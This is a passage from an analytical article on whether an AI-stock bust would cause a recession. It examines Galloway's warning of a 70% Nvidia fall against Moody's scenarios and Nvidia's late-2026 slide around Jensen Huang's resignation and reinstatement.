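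The loss of housing wealth made the 2008 crisis much worse, and an AI bust might not cause a similar loss. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, estimates that people cut their spending by about 2 cents for every dollar they lose on shares, and by two or three times as much for every dollar of housing wealth they lose. He calculates that a $10 trillion loss on shares would reduce spending by $200 billion. He thinks that probably wouldn't push a healthy economy into recession, but the economy might not be healthy when it happens.

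Krugman is more pessimistic. He isn't sure that AI is a bubble, but thinks that if it is, its bursting "will almost surely cause a recession", followed by years of high unemployment. He also doesn't expect the White House and Congress to agree on a rescue. Furman's forecast depends on his simulation's assumption that the Federal Reserve will respond to a weaker economy in its usual way. With inflation above target, the Fed may be slower to cut interest rates than it was in earlier crashes.

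The market fall that might accompany a 70% drop in Nvidia seems more likely to cause Furman's modest loss than Baker's recession, as long as lenders don't get into trouble. Chinn similarly concludes that the losses up to early November would slow the economy without shrinking it, because consumption was growing 2.5% a year. But he warns that a disorderly fall could also make people and companies cautious, which these calculations leave out.

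### Moody's four scenarios

Galloway's hosts had already modeled his two outcomes. The notes to the episode refer listeners to a paper by Moody's Analytics with four possible paths for AI and the economy. The slides for the companion webinar, Moody’s Analytics' *Macroeconomic Consequences of AI* (2026), describe them this way:

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Empowered Economy (the baseline) | 45% | AI raises productivity growth by an amount within historical bounds |
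| AI Falls Flat | 25% | Shares fall about 25% and a short, shallow recession follows |
| Job Market Upheaval | 15% or 20% | AI justifies high share prices but eliminates many jobs, causing a recession |
| Productivity Boon | 15% | AI creates more jobs than it destroys, as the internet did in the late 1990s |

The slides give both figures for Job Market Upheaval, but only 15% brings the total to 100%. According to AllMind's automated news summary, *Top economists says companies are close to a 'Cortes moment' on AI*, Zandi instead assigns 20% to the upheaval and 40% to the baseline.

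Galloway's two possibilities are close to Moody's scenarios AI Falls Flat and Job Market Upheaval. Moody's gave them a combined probability of 40% to 45%, so it thought that probably neither would happen. It also expected a much smaller fall than Galloway did, 25% in the S&P 500. The index would fall that much if the 40% of it that Galloway refers to lost about 63% and nothing else moved, but Moody's scenario doesn't confine the losses to AI companies.

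In Moody's AI Falls Flat scenario, AI companies struggle to raise money and pay their debts, and rising defaults strain the financial system. Consumption falls because people lose their jobs as well as their wealth, and employers are slow to hire again. The S&P 500 reaches its low by the third quarter of 2026. The actual fall began in October, and by November 20 it was less than half as large as the one in the scenario.

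Moody's and Furman may not disagree much, since Moody's expects a recession from a 25% fall and Furman expects none from a smaller one. In February, Moody's estimated that AI would add half a percentage point to American growth in 2026, 0.28 points from the wealth effect and 0.22 from investment. Furman told Krugman that the boost was 0.6 to 0.7 points. The main difference is that Moody's includes the defaults in its scenario, while Furman's simulation leaves them out.

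### Who owns the shares, and who would lose work

About 42% of Americans own no stock (Baker, 2026, *A stock market crash is the quickest way to affordability*). A crash would affect them only through their jobs and the prices they pay. Many of the others own Nvidia without having chosen it. Moody's found that the seven largest technology companies made up, on average, 35% to 37% of the most common types of fund in American workplace retirement plans. A worker with $100,000 in such a fund, 7% of it in Nvidia, would lose about $5,000 if only Nvidia fell 70%, and about $18,000 if all seven stocks halved.

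Richer people would lose far more money, and the economy depends heavily on their spending. Fortune (2025) reported a Moody's finding that the top 10% of earners accounted for half of all consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. If they cancel holidays and eat out less, some hotel staff and waiters who never owned shares will lose work.

The AI companies would probably lay off fewer people than their size suggests. FT中文网's *America’s AI boom is carrying more than investors admit* notes that many of the companies with the biggest profits employ few people for their size. Construction workers and electricians on data center sites are more at risk, because spending on their work stays mostly in the United States. Krugman expects the drop in equipment orders to hurt Taiwan and South Korea most.

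Furman most fears what employers might do after a recession starts. Companies that have been slow to replace workers with AI might lay people off when sales fall and never rehire them. "That terrifies me," he said. Such layoffs would combine the two outcomes that Galloway presents as alternatives, and could do lasting harm even if spending fell only modestly.

Baker argues that most people might be better off after a crash, as long as it doesn't cause another Great Recession. He thinks high share prices largely reflect profits gained at the expense of wages and taxes, and that a crash could make houses cheaper by removing rich buyers from the market. Galloway wants a crash for a similar reason. But cheaper houses help young renters only if they keep their jobs and can still get mortgages.

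## Whether the fall of late 2026 bears Galloway out

Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value between October 6 and November 20, 2026. This is the closest thing so far to a test of Galloway's warning, but the fall hasn't reached 70% from any reasonable starting point, and much of it followed a scandal unrelated to his argument about jobs and revenue.

### Prices from March to December

| Date in 2026 | Price | Reported cause or event |
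|---|---|---|
| March 19 | about $180 | Moody's releases the podcast episode |
| May 14 | about $235 | Record high at the time |
| October 6 | $239.24 at the close, $243.40 at the day's high | Record high, a day after news of Foxconn's best month ever |
| November 6 | about $187 | Doubts about AI spending |
| November 12 | down more than 13% at the open, about 5% by mid-morning | Huang resigns |
| November 19 | about $146 | Two days after Nvidia's results |
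| November 20 | $125.53 (−14.0%) | Reuters reports the accounting inquiry |
| November 23 | about $165 (+31.5%) | The board reinstates Huang |
| December 3 | about $151 | Huang testifies in the Senate |
| December 4 | about $139 (−7.8%) | Late filing, the Senate hearing and OpenAI's flat revenue |
| December 7 | about $131 in early trading | Continuing worry about the accounts |

The widely reported October high of $243.40 is an intraday price. *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, records a price of $243.37 in early trading on October 6. The shares closed about $4 lower that day. Using the close instead of the high hardly affects the result, since the fall to November 20 is 48.4% from the day's high and 47.5% from the close.

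Some of the other prices have to be calculated. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Breaks to $238.90, Setting a New 52-Week High* (2026) puts the October 5 price 1.46% above the May high, so that high was about $235. For December 4, 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026) gives a mid-morning price of $136.81, down 9.14%. That implies a close of $150.57 the day before, and a 7.81% fall from that close gives $138.81.

### Huang's resignation and return

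On Sunday, November 8, Nvidia's board opened its investigation into Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. American officials accuse her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The Justice Department said later in the month that it had reached no conclusion. Investors faced the risk that the US government would respond with tighter export controls or penalties, or that Nvidia would lose its chief executive.

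Almazora cites a Reuters estimate that Nvidia had already lost about $600 billion in market value that week when Huang resigned on Thursday, November 12. That is roughly $25 a share. Some lawmakers had called on him to resign, and congressional leaders wanted investigations into the risks to national security. Colette Kress became interim chief executive while remaining chief financial officer. *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the shares recovered more than half of their opening loss within about an hour, so investors may have expected the resignation or even wanted it.

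The worst losses came the following week, although Nvidia reported record revenue and raised its forecast. Washington had restricted the rental of American chips to Chinese companies, the SEC's investigation became public, and on Friday Reuters reported that it concerned accounting. *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026) calls it Nvidia's worst week since the 2008 financial crisis.

The board said on November 17 that it did not intend to bring Huang back, but six days later it voted unanimously to reinstate him. Inquisitr cites an NBC News report that President Trump, Vice President Vance and other officials had pressed the board to rehire him. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) quotes Trump calling his own intervention "very important". Nvidia said in its announcement that, based on information senior government officials had given the board,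 it was confident his return posed no national security risk.

Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in market capitalization that day, the largest one-day increase any company has recorded, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). By the morning of December 7, the shares had lost about 85% of that gain, with Huang still in charge. In the meantime, S&P Global Ratings had warned that it might lower Nvidia's credit rating because his departure and return had exposed weak oversight by the board.

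### How close the shares came to a 70% fall

Galloway named no starting price, so the table tries the three most plausible ones.

| Starting point | 70% lower | Change by November 20 | Change by December 4 | Further fall needed from $125.53 | Further fall needed from $138.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March, about $180 | $54 | −30% | −23% | 57% | 61% |
| October 6 close, $239.24 | $72 | −47.5% | −42% | 43% | 48% |
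| October 6 high, $243.40 | $73 | −48% | −43% | 42% | 47% |

By November 20, Nvidia's shares had fallen 48% from their October high. To be down 70% from that high, they would have had to lose another 42% of their remaining value, a fall nearly as severe as the first.

The March price is the fairest starting point for the podcast remark, because it is what a listener could have sold for. Nvidia's lowest close was less than 35% below that price. Galloway's June forecast of a 50% to 70% fall in AI valuations has not come true for Nvidia so far either. The shares never cost more than about $235 before October, so a 50% fall from their June price would have taken them to about $118 or lower, and they have not closed that low. That forecast runs until June 2028, though, and covers other companies too.

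A listener who sold in March would have had to wait a long time to come out ahead. Shares worth $10,000 in mid-March were worth about $13,100 at the May high and $13,300 at the close on October 6. By then, someone who had bet against Nvidia by borrowing shares and selling them would have been down a third of the stake, and might well have given up. On November 6 the shares were still worth slightly more than in March. They were worth about $7,000 on November 20 and about $7,700 on December 4.

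The seller therefore came out ahead, but the whole advantage arose after November 8. If the comparison had stopped on the last trading day before the board opened its investigation, selling in March would have looked like a small mistake.

### A scandal, or weak demand for AI?

One explanation is that a scandal at one company caused the fall, which would leave Galloway's reasoning untested. Bret Kenwell, an analyst at the broker eToro, took this view on the day Huang resigned, telling InvestmentNews that one company's leadership troubles "should not be confused with the end of AI investment". Another explanation is that investors were already losing faith in AI's profits, and the scandal prompted them to act.

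The dates support the second explanation more than is usually recognized. Ma counts seven straight weekly declines up to November 20, five of them before November 8, so the shares had been falling since the week of their record. The technology analyst Nick Patience recalls in a post that The New York Times published its first story about the Megaspeed executive about a week after an Nvidia conference on October 21 and 22. By Patience's dates, at least three of the weekly declines came before any public sign of the scandal.

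By November 6 Nvidia had fallen 22% from its record close. *Up 28% in 2026, NVIDIA Just Tapped an All-Time High* (Moadel, 2026) reported a 28% gain for the year in early October, which means the shares had started 2026 at about $187. They were back at that price before Huang's troubles became a crisis. The hyperscalers' shares had done at least as badly, although none of those companies had a chief executive under investigation for ties to a suspected spy. In early November Krugman put the fall in their shares at 27% from the peak.

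Bomey attributes the slump to declining confidence and tighter credit as well as the scandal, and adds that voters in the midterm elections had backed moratoriums on data centers. Such moratoriums could reduce Nvidia's chip sales even though customers still want the chips, which isn't the weakness Galloway predicted.

The fall can be roughly divided into three parts. The shares lost about $114 between October 6 and November 20, including $52, or 46%, by November 6. The reinstatement restored almost $40, or 35% of the total, which is a reasonable first estimate of how much losing Huang had lowered the price. The remaining 19% could reflect the accounting inquiry, export controls, or more pessimism about AI.

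These shares are approximate. Some of the October loss may have come from the first news stories about Megaspeed. The reinstatement estimate is probably too high, because oil prices fell sharply on November 23 and most of the market rose.

Movements in other AI shares help distinguish between the two explanations. The table compares the day Huang returned with the day of the late filing and the OpenAI news. The December figures for CoreWeave and AMD are from an hour before the close, as reported in the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

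| | November 23 | December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | +31.5% | −7.8% |
| CoreWeave | +22.3% | −12% |
| AMD | +6.9% | −7.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +6.5% | −2.4% |
| S&P 500 | +4.7% | −1.5% |

CoreWeave's shares are poor evidence either way, because the company relies partly on Nvidia's backing and a scandal at Nvidia can hurt it even if demand for AI is strong. The same may be true of other neoclouds. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026) reports that IREN, which also rents out AI computing, rose 23.5% that day.

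AMD is more informative because it competes with Nvidia. Trouble that affected only Nvidia should do AMD no harm and might win it some customers, whereas weak demand for AI chips would hurt both. On November 23 AMD did about as well as the Nasdaq, while Nvidia gained almost five times as much. That is what one would expect if the news mattered mainly to Nvidia. On December 4 AMD fell as much as Nvidia and more than three times as much as the Nasdaq. AMD had not missed a filing deadline, and Broadcom, which hadn't either, was down 8.1%. Most of Nvidia's loss that day therefore probably came from worry about AI spending in general. (AMD isn't a perfect comparison, because tighter export controls would reduce its sales as well.)

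Still, the November 23 jump is hard to explain by demand. The board changed only who ran the company, and the shares rose by nearly a third. Patience thought at the time of the resignation that demand for Nvidia's systems didn't depend on the chief executive. If that is right, investors were paying for something else, perhaps Huang's influence in Washington or an end to the confusion.

Both explanations could also be true. Patience calls Huang Nvidia's main dealmaker, and Ryuta Makino of Gabelli Funds expected his exit to affect the whole AI supply chain because "a lot of this was propped up by Jensen himself". If Nvidia's financing of its customers relied on Huang, his departure would put the sales that were already weakest at risk. Less than a week after the resignation, Patience (2026) reported in *No Leather Jacket Required* that the neoclouds Nvidia had helped to finance were finding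 it harder to raise money.

Oracle's shares may be the best evidence for Galloway. The company has borrowed heavily to build data centers for AI developers, and Xinhua reports that its shares slid on December 4 to their lowest price in more than three years. They traded at around $100 in late 2023 and peaked at a close of about $328 in September 2025, so a new three-year low implies a fall of roughly 70%. An important AI company's shares have already fallen about as far as Galloway warned Nvidia's could, without a comparable scandal. But Oracle has much more debt than Nvidia, so the fall in its shares doesn't mean Nvidia's will fall as far.

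Although investors were afraid, Nvidia's revenue was still doubling. Galloway had expected a disappointing Nvidia earnings report to start the fall, and none did. OpenAI's flat revenue is closer to the trouble he described, but the news came out only in December, after the largest losses.

The 22% fall before November 8 therefore fits his reasoning best, but it is weak support because Nvidia's shares have lost more than half their value four times since 2002, usually not because of an AI bubble. The rest of the fall supports a more general warning that an expensive, dominant company can quickly lose its investors' trust.

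His remark that everyone would feel a 70% fall remains untested, but the losses on December 4 were unusually concentrated. Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reports that most American shares were rising that afternoon while AI shares dragged the indexes down. Even Anthropic was only 1% lower, which suggests that investors saw OpenAI's trouble as partly good for its rival. By that day's close, the S&P 500 was about 7% below its October 6 level, compared with 42% for Nvidia.

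### What Galloway has said since November

The day after Huang resigned, Galloway (2026) opened *Spy vs. AI* with the sentence "This is going to get much worse." He was writing about national security, and argued that the affair could have exposed Huang to blackmail and that the United States had bet its economy and its technological lead on AI while relying on a company with poor security. As a forecast of the share price, his opening sentence would have been right for a week, until the low on November 20, and badly wrong on November 23.

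He blamed the board. Excluding Huang, half the directors had joined when Nvidia still made chips for video games, and the average director had served almost 15 years, nearly twice the average for the S&P 500. None had significant experience in national security. He called it a "middling board" built to approve whatever Huang wanted. Over the next ten days, the directors gave his criticism some support by first ruling out Huang's return and then voting for it unanimously under pressure from the White House.

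Galloway has kept talking about Nvidia in public. In *Scott Galloway on Jensen Huang’s week*, posted on December 5, Acosta (2026) talked with him about Huang's future. Sexton (2026), writing for the conservative site HotAir, had also criticized Galloway's comments about technology billionaires in *Scott Galloway Doesn't Understand the People He's Talking About*, accusing him of misunderstanding what motivates them.

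The November essay also contains a different reason for Nvidia's sales to fall from the one Galloway gave in March. He cites an analysis of espionage against American companies, which found that revenue at the targeted businesses fell about 40% within five years and had not recovered three years after that. He doesn't apply the figure to Nvidia, and nobody has shown that spies obtained its designs. If they had, Chinese competitors might take some of Nvidia's customers, and its shares could then fall 70% even if AI companies earned the revenue that investors expected.
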